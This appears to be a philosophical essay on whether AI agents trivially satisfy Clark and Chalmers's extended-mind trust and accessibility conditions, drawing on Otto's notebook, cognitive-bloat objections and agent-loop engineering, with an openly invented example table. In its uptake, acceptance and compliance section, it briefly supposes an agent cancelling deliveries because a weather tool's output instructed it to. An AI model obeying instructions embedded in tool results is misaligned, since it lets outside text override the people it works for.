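# Do AI systems trivially satisfy the extended-mind conditions of trust and accessibility?

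## What are the trust and accessibility conditions, and what is an AI agent built from?

The extended-mind thesis holds that a person's mind can include objects outside the body, such as a notebook, if the person relies on them in the right way. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers named the thesis in *The Extended Mind* (1998) and gave its best-known example, a man who uses a notebook in place of his memory. They also listed the features that make the example persuasive: the man uses the notebook constantly, gets at its contents easily, believes them without checking, and wrote them down because he believed them at the time. These features are the trust and accessibility conditions, and philosophers still disagree about how much of the world would count as part of the mind under them.

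An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it reasons, calls tools and acts on the results. The tools may be search engines, databases, calculators or other programs, and their output is added to the text the model works from next. Such an agent might seem to relate to each of its tools as the man does to his notebook. If so, Clark and Chalmers's conditions would count almost anything within the agent's reach as part of it, and they could not be used to tell where the agent ends.

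### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers start with the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps below. A player can rotate a shape in imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whom Clark and Chalmers cite, found that turning a shape through 90 degrees takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds mentally. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, instead of rotating it mentally. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer. Most people would call the implant's work part of the player's thinking. The button performs the same computation, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull.

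This comparison applies a general rule, the parity principle, under which a process that would count as cognitive if it happened in the head also counts as cognitive when it happens outside. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark calls the principle a rule of thumb and adds to its wording that the outside thing is part of the cognitive process "for that time". A resource can therefore join a process and later leave it.

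The Tetris example concerns something a player does in about a second. Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with the story of Inga and Otto. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. It seems plain that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he too believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and that part of this belief was in the notebook. They add a Twin Otto, who is identical to Otto from the skin inward but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st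 Street, so the two men act on different beliefs.

Many readers want to say instead that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street after he looks. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step". He replies that nobody describes Inga as first believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Otto is so used to the notebook that the extra step complicates the explanation of what he does without explaining anything more.

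Clark and Chalmers treat other differences similarly. A thief could take the notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto cannot read the notebook in the dark or in the shower, but Inga also keeps her beliefs while she sleeps, when she cannot use them. They do make concessions, and the conditions come from these. If the notebook were often missing when its contents would help, "there might be a problem". They would also hesitate to call a memory a belief if the person had to struggle to retrieve it, with mixed results.

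### The four conditions

Having argued for Otto, Clark and Chalmers ask how far to go. Does a person believe whatever is in her Filofax, or on the Internet? Does Otto believe an entry that somebody else has slipped into his notebook? They decline to give categorical answers and list four features of Otto's case:

1. Constancy: the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, in the sense that he rarely acts without consulting it when its information would be relevant.
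2. Accessibility: the information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. Automatic endorsement: on retrieving the information, Otto accepts it without scrutiny.
4. Past endorsement: Otto consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

The first condition requires that Otto always have the notebook to hand and that he in fact use it. Clark and Chalmers apply this to the Filofax. An owner who often acts without opening it, or who answers "I don't know" to questions it could settle, has a weaker claim to believe what is in it. Clark's later version keeps both requirements, since the resource must be "reliably available and typically invoked". In a footnote to the original paper, he and Chalmers allow that constancy may depend only on present dispositions, so a long history with the resource may not be necessary.

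What counts as endorsement is less clear. Chalmers has since said that "endorse" means, more or less, "occurrently believe", or have the belief actively in mind. Clark says the person should trust the information about as much as a clear memory, and should not usually scrutinize it as people do one another's opinions.

Clark and Chalmers call the status of the fourth condition, past endorsement, arguable, because people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without first consciously accepting them. They insist that the first three features "certainly play a crucial role", and Clark's restatement includes only those three. Philosophers often call them the "trust and glue" criteria, a label that Carter and Kallestrup (2018) also use in *Extended circularity*. Past endorsement is the only one of the four conditions that concerns how the information got into the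 resource, so dropping it makes it harder to answer the objection of cognitive bloat, that the thesis lets far too much of the world into the mind.

Clark says Otto's notebook and the neural implant meet his three criteria. A book in his home library does not, and other people usually don't either. He also rules out Google on a mobile phone because its results are not automatically endorsed, so it fails on trust.

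Clark and Chalmers present the list as features of their central case that make the notion of extended belief "so clearly applicable there". As cases lose these features, the word "belief" applies less well, and in intermediate cases there may be no fact about whether it applies. They expect the Internet to fail on several counts unless its user is "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting".

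In his blog post *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, a persistent critic of the thesis, treated the four features as necessary and sufficient conditions and offered a counterexample. Dotto always recalls the right name for a face but distrusts his memory and refuses to rely on it. The third condition implies that Dotto has no memory of the names, which seems wrong. Chalmers replied in the comments, under the initials "djc", that he and Clark had never meant the features as necessary and sufficient. He called the list "more of an indicator than a sufficient condition". He compared it to the features of games, some of which matter a great deal to Monopoly's being a game, though ring-a-roses can lack them and still be a game.

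Aizawa fairly replied that the remark about the Internet is relevant only if failing the conditions counts against a candidate. Chalmers granted a weak version of this: lacking too many of the features is a sign that something is not a belief. Meeting all four conditions is therefore strong evidence that a resource holds a person's beliefs, and missing one weakens the case without settling it. For AI agents, this means the list can't prove that a database belongs to an agent, or rule it out because of a single failure. But if nearly everything an agent can reach had these features to a high degree, the list would lose its value as evidence, because it would no longer separate one resource from another.

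### Processes and standing beliefs

The Tetris button and Otto's notebook support two different claims. Extended cognition is the claim that cognitive processes, such as rotating a shape or multiplying two numbers, can take place partly outside the body. Extended mind is the claim that mental states can also be partly outside the body, especially standing beliefs, which people hold even while thinking of something else. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers says that he and Clark distinguished processes from states because it is not obvious that extending one extends the other. Carter and Kallestrup say outright that extended cognition does not entail extended mind, and that philosophers often accept the first while resisting the second. They think readers miss the difference partly because Clark, who thinks of beliefs as processes, moves freely between the two claims.

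Clark and Chalmers drew up the four conditions for the second claim. The conditions suit a resource that holds information before anyone asks for it. They fit a calculator badly, because the product of two seven-digit numbers isn't stored in it beforehand, and nobody can have accepted that product earlier and put it there. One commenter on Aizawa's post made the same complaint, that the conditions cover only storing representations and not manipulating information. Some of an agent's tools store information and others manipulate it. A file of saved notes is a candidate for extended belief, while a program that sorts a table is at most a candidate for extended cognition, and the parity principle applies to it more directly than the four conditions do.

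### What an agent consists of

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and generates more text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produced. The weights usually don't change while the agent works, so any information it gathers during a task has to be stored elsewhere.

The first such place is the context window, the text that the model can read at one step. It has a fixed maximum size, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's output has to fit into it as well. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes "context rot", in which the model recalls what is in the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows, even below the limit.

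The harness is ordinary software around the model that operates the loop, executes tool calls and controls which text reaches the model. To use a tool, the model generates a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and supplies its inputs. The harness, not the model, then runs the program or contacts the outside service, and adds the output, called the tool result, to the context window.

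Many agents also have a memory store, a file or database outside the model that keeps information between steps or sessions. In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude played a Pokémon game, keeping running tallies over thousands of game steps and making maps of the regions it had explored. When the harness cleared the context window, the agent read its notes and carried on. The memory store is the part of an agent that most resembles Otto's notebook.

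Stored text can reach the model in two ways. In retrieval-augmented generation, software automatically searches a store for passages related to the request and adds them to the prompt (the text the model receives) before the model runs. Alternatively, the agent holds only file names, links or saved queries, and loads the contents only if the model generates a tool call to do so. Some systems do both. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads certain instruction files at the start and searches for other files as it works.

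### One request through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how these parts work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's computer. In his example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

1. The harness gathers the material for a prompt: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on what the agent may do on this computer, the current folder and, last, the user's request. OpenAI's server arranges it and adds a system message of its own.
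2. The model generates some reasoning and a tool call, in this case a command to print the README.
3. The harness runs the command on the user's computer and collects the text of the file.
4. It appends the reasoning, the call and the result to the earlier prompt, which otherwise stays as it was.
5. It sends the longer prompt to the model, which may generate another call. One of these later calls has to write the diagram into the file. A single request can involve hundreds of calls.
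6. Eventually the model generates a message for the user instead of a call, reporting that it has added the diagram. The loop stops there.

If the user answers that something is missing from the diagram, the harness sends the whole conversation again with the new message at the end. Each request Codex sends to the model includes all the history the model will get. When the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute. In Bolin's sequence, the harness labels each tool result as a tool's output and passes it on without checking whether it is true.

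The tools have different owners. Bolin's sample list has a command line and a planning tool that come with Codex, a web search that OpenAI provides through its servers, and a weather service that the user has connected. The model receives all four in one list, but Codex's sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, covers only the command line, and outside services have to enforce their own limits.

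Even the meaning of "agent" varies in this literature. Bolin mostly uses it for the harness, writing that the agent executes the model's tool calls. Anthropic emphasizes the large language model (LLM) in its short definition, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) prefer to describe a model operating inside a harness in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how engineers build these systems. They cite Clark and Chalmers for the idea that the boundary between agent and environment is "a design choice with real performance consequences", but don't discuss the stronger claims about minds.

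Where the line goes matters for more than performance. Somebody who has to stop the README agent needs to know whether ending the loop is enough, or whether the saved notes and connected services are also part of the agent. An auditor needs to know whose records to collect. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a log of every model call, tool call and result, which an auditor could use to reconstruct a whole run, but the log would show only what the weather service returned, not how the service arrived at it. Zhou and colleagues count clear "responsibility boundaries" among the benefits of standard rules for connecting agents to tools. The philosophical and practical questions are closest when assigning blame. Suppose the weather service returns a false forecast and the agent cancels a delivery because of it. The agent made a mistake if the service is part of it; otherwise,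 somebody misinformed the agent, and the complaint should go to whoever runs the service.

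## Why might an AI agent meet the conditions for almost any resource?

Clark and Chalmers made an exception for an Internet user who is "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting." Few people fit that description in 1998, but almost any AI agent does today. The agent that edited the README, for example, was about as computer-reliant as anything could be, since everything it learned about the project, apart from its instructions and the user's request, came through tool calls. It was facile with the technology because it produced its calls directly in the format that the tools expect. It also looks trusting, because the harness put the contents of the file straight into the context window and the model continued from there. These three traits correspond roughly to the conditions of constancy, accessibility and automatic endorsement. If the Internet qualifies for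 such a user, many other resources might too.

### The argument in four premises

1. A connected tool is available to the agent at every step.
2. Calling it costs little.
3. Its output goes into the context window and shapes the next step, with no separate act of belief.
4. Developers can connect almost anything that has a software interface.

Premise 1 should establish constancy, premise 2 accessibility, and premise 3 automatic endorsement. Premise 4 then extends the result from a few tools to nearly every resource. If almost any resource meets the conditions, they do little to distinguish resources that are part of the agent's mind from those that are not. Requiring past endorsement would exclude many resources, since no agent accepted tomorrow's forecast before the weather service issued it, but Clark's later list of conditions omits this requirement.

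This version of the argument is a reconstruction from points that several writers make separately. The cognitive scientist Trott comes closest to stating it in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*. He asks whether a language model with a search engine has every indexed web page as a part, and whether one with access to Python has all of Python. He also raises the worry about cognitive bloat, though he applies it to people with smartphones. He suggests counting the model, the calls it makes and at least the pages it opens in a given operation. This excludes most of the web, but it also means that the system changes with every call, which suits cognitive processes better than standing beliefs.

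Premise 1 is true, but it shows only that the tools are constantly available, and constancy also requires use. In Bolin's example, the harness includes the list of tools in every prompt, so the model can call any of them at any step. But an agent could have a weather service on its list for a hundred steps and never call it. Clark and Chalmers sometimes write as if a calculator or Filofax were coupled to its owner reliably enough just by being "always there when I need them." *Cognitive Workspace* (2025), a paper on memory for language models, also leaves out use, giving the condition as "constant availability." Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, argues that the parity principle "holds directly" for a language model working with an indexed file system, but he also requires the model to consult the files. He considers a model that "already knows" the answer and skips the files a closed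 system.

*Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) gives timings relevant to premise 2. It puts one reasoning step of a language model at about a second. A memory store running inside the agent's own program answered in 80 to 165 microseconds. A cloud database takes about 110 milliseconds, plus another 200 to 400 milliseconds if a remote service converts the query into the numerical form the database searches. Even the slow route is therefore usually quicker than the model's own step.

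Khan and Lipizzi still think it is too slow for one purpose. They ask how many lookups an agent can afford at each step if memory may take up only a share β of the total time:

f_max = β / (1 − β) × r / c

Let r be the time for one reasoning step and c the time for one lookup. With β at 10 percent and r at one second, the fast store allows about 953 lookups per step and the cloud database allows 0.36, or roughly one lookup every three steps. They conclude that the fast store could serve as the agent's working memory, while the cloud database is an outside service that the agent consults. Otto's notebook allows fewer lookups than either because finding a page takes seconds, and they class it as long-term memory.

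The trust and accessibility conditions concern standing beliefs, which are long-term, so the few seconds Otto takes to consult his notebook are the better standard for speed. Clark and Chalmers also imagine Lucy, whose memory has only a slow connection to the rest of her mind, and they think she clearly believes the information stored there. Premise 2 is right about most digital tools by that standard, but it fails for tools that take an hour, charge a lot or need several attempts.

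Premise 4 looks the safest. Zhou and colleagues describe a move from custom code for each connection to shared protocols, which are machine-readable rules for finding out what a service offers and calling it. The resource can even be a person, since a tool can pass someone a question and return the reply. Clark and Chalmers allowed that a waiter or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs. But the premise is about what developers can connect, and passwords, fees and permissions keep any particular agent from using most of those resources.

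### Uptake, acceptance and compliance

Premise 3 runs together things that an agent can do separately with a tool's output:

- Uptake: the output enters the context window and influences what the model produces next.
- Acceptance: the agent treats the content as true in its reasoning, answer or action.
- Compliance: the agent follows an instruction contained in the output.

Suppose a weather service returns the text "Heavy rain from 3 p.m. Cancel all deliveries." If an agent notes the forecast, finds that two other services disagree and keeps to its schedule, it has taken the forecast into account without accepting it. If it moves the afternoon deliveries to the morning, it has accepted the forecast without complying with the instruction. If it cancels the deliveries because the text told it to, it has complied. An agent can also comply with an instruction such as "answer in French", which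 makes no claim for it to accept.

Even the claim that a model uses the text it is given needs some evidence. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built a system called Digital Andy, in which GPT-3.5 answered questions about Clark's philosophy with the help of passages from 58 of his publications. They wrote that if the model did not use the passages, there would be little reason to treat the database as part of its memory. Good answers alone could not show that it used them, because the model could identify Otto with retrieval switched off, provided the prompt told it to impersonate Clark. It had presumably learned about Otto in training. A question about Clark's cat, Lolo, gave better evidence, because the model could identify the cat only when the software had retrieved a paragraph that mentioned it. In that case, the retrieved text must have shaped the answer.

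Premise 3 establishes only how output reaches the model, not that the model automatically endorses it. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that feedback from the world reaches the model mostly as text in its context window. The harness in Bolin's example checks nothing, but the model can check the output in the reasoning that follows. The lack of a separate act of belief also doesn't show that the model believes the output. People read newspaper stories without any such act, and they disbelieve some of them.

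A defender of the argument might reply that a language model has no beliefs beyond the influence that text has on its output, so for the model, endorsing a text can only mean being influenced by it. On that view, an agent that quoted a web page to refute it would be endorsing the page. Otto's case was persuasive because he acted on the address in his notebook and walked to 53rd Street.

The trust condition describes what Otto does, whether or not he is wise to do it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which discusses people who use language models, argues that a well-used model fails the conditions because users should not endorse its output automatically. This is sound advice, but the same paper calls automatic endorsement the dominant way human-AI teams fail. If so, many users meet the condition by using the model badly. For agents too, what matters is how often they accept tool output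 unchecked, which researchers can measure.

### Turning the conditions into a test

Clark and Chalmers set no numerical thresholds, so a version of the conditions that adds them is also a reconstruction. It uses three quantities for each resource: the consultation rate (the share of relevant occasions on which the agent consults it), the access burden (the time, money and effort a lookup takes) and the acceptance rate (the share of retrieved contents that the agent accepts without first checking them, to match the words "without scrutiny"). A resource passes if both rates are high enough and the access burden is low enough.

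In an example with invented numbers, an agent plans deliveries for a small shop. The lenient thresholds are a consultation rate of at least 50 percent, a lookup time of at most 5 seconds and an acceptance rate of at least 70 percent. The strict ones are 90 percent, 1 second and 95 percent.

| Resource | Consultation rate | Time per lookup | Acceptance rate | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
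| The agent's saved notes | 96% | 0.1 s | 98% | Pass | Pass |
| Customer database | 93% | 0.3 s | 97% | Pass | Pass |
| Weather service | 70% | 0.5 s | 96% | Pass | Fail |
| Web search | 55% | 2 s | 75% | Pass | Fail |
| Shop manager, by message | 10% | 10 min | 99% | Fail | Fail |

Four of the five resources pass under the lenient thresholds and two under the strict ones. The weather service fails the strict test only because the agent doesn't consult it often enough. The agent accepts what the manager tells it more readily than information from any other resource, but it seldom asks the manager anything and has to wait a long time for an answer.

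Somebody could lower the thresholds until the manager passed as well, but that would show nothing about agents, because low enough thresholds would also admit every book in a person's library. For the triviality argument to work, nearly all of an agent's resources must score so close to the top that no reasonable thresholds would separate them, and in the invented example they don't.

Two decisions made before measurement affect the scores. The first is which occasions count as relevant. Suppose rain would have mattered to 120 of the shop's deliveries and the agent checked the forecast for 84 of them. The consultation rate is then 70 percent. If the evaluator counted an occasion as relevant only when the agent called the tool, the rate would be 100 percent for every tool the agent had ever used, and all of those tools would trivially meet the constancy condition. Someone therefore has to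 judge relevance independently of what the agent did.

The other decision is what counts as one resource. Web search as a whole might meet the conditions even though no single page does, because the agent opens most pages once and never returns. Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less likely to credit Otto with a standing belief based on a book he consulted as a "one-off". So an agent's constant use of a search engine would not make the indexed web part of its mind, which answers part of Trott's question.

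### Three strengths of "trivially"

The claim that agents trivially satisfy the conditions could mean any of the following:

- By architecture: any agent meets the conditions for any tool, simply because of how agents work.
- By configuration: a developer can set up an agent so that it meets the conditions for whatever resource the developer chooses.
- In practice: today's agents do meet the conditions for most of the resources they have.

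Khan and Lipizzi's agents are a counterexample to the claim about architecture. They saved up to 17 items in a store that returned results in about 100 microseconds, but they read it only once per run and retrieved at most eight items. Without a filter against duplicate entries, they missed facts that the store contained. This looks more like a failure to consult the store than a failure of automatic endorsement, which is what Khan and Lipizzi call it, since the agents did not reject anything they retrieved. Either way, a store can be fast and always available without the agent relying on it as Otto relies on his notebook.

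The claim about configuration is more plausible. Khan and Lipizzi also built a "loop guard", software that checks the store before every action to see whether the agent has already done the same thing, and then acts on the answer. Consulting the store and accepting its contents therefore no longer depend on the model's choices. A developer could similarly have the harness fetch the forecast from the weather service before each delivery and postpone the delivery if rain is expected. "Whatever resource" is still too strong, because no such arrangement would make the shop manager reply within a second, but the claim may be nearly right for fast digital services.

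In Digital Andy, the surrounding application searched the database and gave the passages to the model, which had no part in starting the search. Smart and colleagues concluded that the system did not qualify as an extended AI, since Otto opens his notebook himself, though they did not all agree on how much this mattered. They added that the objection does not apply to models that make their own tool calls. But such models can also skip the lookup, as Khan and Lipizzi's agents mostly did. A developer can guarantee the lookup by having the application perform it, but then the objection to Digital Andy applies again.

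One solution is to count the harness as part of the agent, as van Duijn and colleagues do when they define an agentic LLM as a language model plus its harness. Any lookup by the harness is then the agent's own. But this definition settles in advance part of the agent's boundary, which we hoped the conditions would help us find.

If a developer could make almost any resource meet the conditions by configuring the agent differently, that would also be only a limited problem for the conditions. They could still include some of the finished agent's resources and exclude others. Similarly, Otto could have used a diary or a wall calendar instead of his notebook, but that doesn't make every diary and calendar part of his mind.

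Only the claim about practice would make the conditions useless as evidence, and only measurements of real agents can support it. The four premises make it likely that a tool is available, quick to call and able to influence the model, but they don't establish how often agents consult their tools or how often they accept the results.

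## Did the conditions draw a usable line for human minds?

Otto filled his notebook himself, but most people also depend on sources that somebody else wrote. The cognitive bloat objection is that the conditions would make these sources part of the mind too. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, uses the example of directory assistance, the telephone service that gives callers any listed number. Otto can always reach the operator, gets a number without difficulty, accepts it without question and dials it. He therefore meets the first three conditions for the whole directory, so he already has a belief about what each listed person's number is, provided he remembers how to call the operator. Rupert thinks this is absurd, since nobody would say that Otto knows Rupert's number in the ordinary sense of the word.

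Requiring past endorsement would exclude these numbers, because Otto has never thought about most of them, let alone accepted them. Rupert argues that supporters of the extended mind cannot comfortably use this condition. Clark and Chalmers already doubted it, since people never consciously accepted some of their ordinary beliefs, and it would be arbitrary to ask more of beliefs stored outside the organism. Rupert adds that conscious acceptance takes place inside the organism, so making it essential gives internal processes a special status that the extended-mind thesis was supposed to deny.

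A supporter could accept that the inside is special in this one way and still say that some beliefs are stored outside. Rupert thinks she would then lose to a more cautious rival, the hypothesis of embedded cognition. It holds that thinking depends heavily on outside tools, but that they remain tools. If inner consciousness has the final authority, he finds it more natural to say that Otto uses the notebook. This part of his argument is less convincing, because where a belief starts does not settle where it is stored. A will is valid because somebody signed it, but the will is still the document. Rupert's example is harder for Clark to answer, because Clark's later list of conditions leaves out past endorsement and so nothing on it excludes the directory.

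Carter and Kallestrup tell a similar story about Telo, who has a normal memory and keeps a phone book in his desk drawer. They think Clark's three conditions get easy cases right. For example, a map that somebody consults once is neither reliably available nor easy to get at when needed. The phone book is a harder case. A defender could say that it isn't accessible enough because Telo doesn't carry it around, but they point out that a small change to the story would make it accessible enough.

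### Clark's verdict on Google

Clark answers such worries in *Memento's Revenge* with three "rough-and-ready" criteria, which admit Otto's notebook but exclude a library book and Google on a phone. He explains only the exclusion of Google, which he says would fail condition 2. That condition is automatic endorsement, whereas the second feature on the 1998 list was accessibility. The library book presumably fails because it stays at home and its owner seldom opens it.

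Whether Google counts as part of someone's mind therefore depends on her habits, since a phone makes the other two conditions easy to meet and only her caution about search results rules Google out. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, observe that many people take their iPhones everywhere and rely on them to find their way, remember things and make plans. Suppose one of these people accepts search results about opening hours, capital cities and actors' birthdays as readily as Otto accepts his own notes. By Clark's criteria, she believes millions of things she has never thought about. If the results are also true and reliable, she would seem to know these things too, and her knowledge would have grown enormously once she came to trust her phone. Rupert's version of the problem required a call to an operator, which is slower than searching on a phone.

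Carter and Kallestrup explain why it is hard to keep knowledge out of the argument. People know things because they remember them, so if Otto's notebook is part of his memory, it should give him knowledge in the same way. But then Telo seems to know the whole phone book. They also discuss Keith Lehrer's example of TrueTemp, a man who has a thermometer in his head without knowing it. The device regularly gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, and he accepts them. He meets all three of Clark's conditions, yet many philosophers deny that he knows the temperature, plausibly because he has never recognized that the device is reliable.

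Carter and Kallestrup allow that the thermometer might still belong to an extended cognitive process. A defender could therefore prevent the explosion of knowledge by requiring more for knowledge than for belief, but the phone user would still have millions of beliefs. Aizawa's chapter *Extended Cognition, Trust and Glue, and Knowledge* gives further reasons to deny that we can use the conditions to identify when cognitive processes extend.

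### Coupling and constitution

Aizawa and Fred Adams (not the Adams who co-wrote *Cognitive Spread*) argue that the whole extended-mind approach rests on the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to conclude that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. The neurons that drive a muscle, for example, are coupled to it but aren't part of it. If this objection is right, the four conditions describe only an especially close kind of coupling, and a notebook could meet them all and still be outside Otto's mind.

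Adams and Maher reply that supporters don't argue this way. Supporters claim that two coupled things can together make up a third, and they rely on more than coupling to show it. One of Adams and Maher's examples comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who gets from Berkeley to San Jose by choosing the right interstate and staying on it. The road guides him much as a memorized map would. Since a memorized map would be part of the system that finds the way, Haugeland counts the road as part of that system too, though he doesn't claim that it is part of himself.

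Coupling is also more than mere causal contact. Fred Adams and Aizawa ridicule the idea that a pencil thinks because a mathematician writes "2 + 2 = 4" with it. Adams and Maher agree that it doesn't, because she works out the sum first and the pencil only records it. But if she multiplies two eight-digit numbers on paper, the positions of the numerals help produce the answer, and the writing is part of the calculation.

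Adams and Maher still think the objection raises a good question. When a man called Nat goes bungee jumping, nobody can explain how his body or the cord moves without mentioning the other. The two are tightly coupled, but none of Nat's thinking takes place in the cord. Something other than coupling must distinguish Nat and his cord from Otto and his notebook, and they look for that difference in a system's responsibility for what its symbols mean.

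Clark's answer has to come partly from his reply to a different critic, Terry Dartnall, who objected that a chip containing a treatise on nuclear physics would not give its owner any knowledge of physics. Clark responds that he never took the notebook to be a cognitive system by itself, and that a single neuron isn't one either. The notebook plays a cognitive role only within the rest of Otto's information processing, and Clark uses the parity principle to test for that role. This reply also works against Fred Adams and Aizawa, since a neuron can be part of a thinking system without doing any thinking.

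It clears Clark of the fallacy, but his case then depends on how well he can describe the notebook's role. His critics agree that cognition could extend in principle. *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition* grants that many forms of functionalism allow it, and does not consider the mere possibility radical. They disagree with him about whether people like Otto are actual cases. For stored beliefs, the trust and accessibility conditions are Clark's main description of the role the notebook must play for Otto to be one.

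### Gertler's demon, twins and robot

Bringing back past endorsement would exclude Rupert's operator, but *The Narrow Mind* offers a case that Gertler thinks meets all four conditions and still gives the wrong result. An evil demon controls Elsa's thoughts by giving her whatever active beliefs it likes. The demon never sleeps, so it is always available. The beliefs it supplies arrive without effort, and she can't help accepting them. She even consented in advance, because she wanted to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs and mistook the demon for a virtuous creature. If Elsa then reads Descartes and wonders whether something outside her is controlling her thoughts, she seems to mean something outside her mind. She would be right, but the conditions make the demon part of her mind.

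The case does not fit the conditions as well as Gertler thinks. Otto looks things up when he needs them, but Elsa never consults the demon and cannot get specific information from it when she wants it. The past-endorsement condition also requires her to have endorsed the information itself, and she approved only of the demon, not of the beliefs it later gave her. Gertler could fix the first problem by having the demon answer whenever Elsa tries to remember something. It would then work much like a memory implant, and a supporter of the extended mind might accept it as part of Elsa's mind, however malicious it was. Gertler expects Clark and Chalmers to accept even the original demon as part of her mind.

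In Gertler's second case, Otto has a twin brother, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and the two share a notebook. Each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. If the notebook holds beliefs for both of them, their minds overlap, and each has exactly the same access to these beliefs as the other. Gertler finds this troubling because people seem to have special access to their own minds. She considers the reply that Otto at least has a special way of knowing that the beliefs are his, and answers it by imagining that somebody secretly replaces the notebook for an hour with a copy that lists the museum on 51st Street. Otto reads the copy and gets his own standing belief wrong, because he assumes that this is the notebook he normally relies on. Ingo has to make the same assumption to find out what Otto believes.

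Clark had already considered shared access in *Memento's Revenge*. He imagines a future technology that lets one person occasionally read another's stored memories, and asks whether those memories would be any less the owner's. He also mentions multiple personality, where two personalities might share childhood memories. In his view, it is only a contingent fact that no one else can access a person's biological memory. This seems a good answer for memories. The twins' minds would still overlap, but on this view we should find that less strange.

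Gertler also questions whether the notebook explains anything Otto does. It affects his walk only by giving him an active belief about the street, and she thinks this belief is enough to explain the walk. If stored information could cause behavior without first producing an active belief, Otto could load his notes into a robot, and the robot's movements would seem to be his behavior. Even if only movements of his own body counted, the robot might use the notes to hit Otto's knee so that his leg shot out. The kick would then count as something Otto did, because his beliefs had caused it.

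A supporter could object that Inga's memory also works by giving her an active belief, so the argument would exclude her memory from her mind too. Gertler accepts this. She concludes that only occurrent states, those active at the moment, are mental in the strict sense, and that stored beliefs are mental only derivatively, wherever they are. This draws a sharp boundary without using the four conditions. Clark calls the position consistent but unattractive, because it would cut people off from the memories and beliefs that shape their decisions. Gertler replies that one lasting organism could unite a person's passing thoughts without being part of them, just as a factory's cars belong together because of their common origin, although the factory is not a car. She admits that this is only a sketch, and few people will want to stop counting stored beliefs as fully part of the mind just to keep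 notebooks out.

### Sprevak's dilemma

Clark's case for Otto relies on functionalism, which Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, describes as the view that a mental state depends on how it functions rather than on what it is made of. The critics had found several differences between notebooks and human memory. For example, people remember the last items on a list especially well, but a notebook doesn't favor them. Rupert also points out that nobody could hold a normal conversation while keeping track of it in a notebook. Wadham explains in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind* that Clark deals with such differences by imagining a Martian who remembers things without favoring the last items on a list. Clark argues that we would still say the Martian had a memory, so that feature isn't essential to memory and Otto's notebook doesn't need it.

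In 2009 the philosopher Mark Sprevak used the same method against the conditions. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, reports his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Functionalists want to allow that Martians could have minds, so they must describe mental states loosely enough to include creatures very different from us.
2. A Martian might store information as ink marks inside its head instead of as patterns of neural activity. On the loose description, these marks would be beliefs.
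3. Otto's notebook does the same job outside the head, so by the parity principle its entries are beliefs too.
4. But a Martian's inner memory could also work like a library or the Internet. It might even be born with a program that calculates Mayan calendar dates 5,000 years into the future, never use it, and not know that it is there. Sprevak says this program would still be a cognitive process.
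5. By parity, somebody with the same program on her desktop computer has a cognitive process that calculates the Mayan calendar, even if she has never run it or heard of it.
6. Clark and Chalmers could object that she never uses the program, so it fails their conditions. But parity forbids them to demand more of outer resources than of inner ones, and some inner processes fail the conditions too.

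Sprevak gives a human example that fails each condition. People don't typically invoke the resources behind their most creative acts. The visual system holds information about eye position that people can't directly access. People also don't automatically endorse what they imagine or desire. If Clark and Chalmers proposed other conditions, Sprevak thinks a suitable Martian could fail those too. A supporter can either keep the conditions and break parity, or keep parity and accept the calendar program, libraries and the Internet as part of the mind. Sprevak considers the second result so plainly false that he counts it against functionalism itself.

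Drayson replies that Sprevak has misread the list. Clark and Chalmers used it to show that the notebook entries work like ordinary standing beliefs, and never said that everything cognitive must have these features. Creativity, eye position and imagination are not standing beliefs, so it doesn't matter that they lack them. The calendar program isn't a standing belief either, so there was no reason to expect the conditions to exclude it. Drayson acknowledges that a supporter would then need a separate list of features for every other kind of mental state, and that all the inner examples of that kind would have to meet it, which she calls "a big ask."

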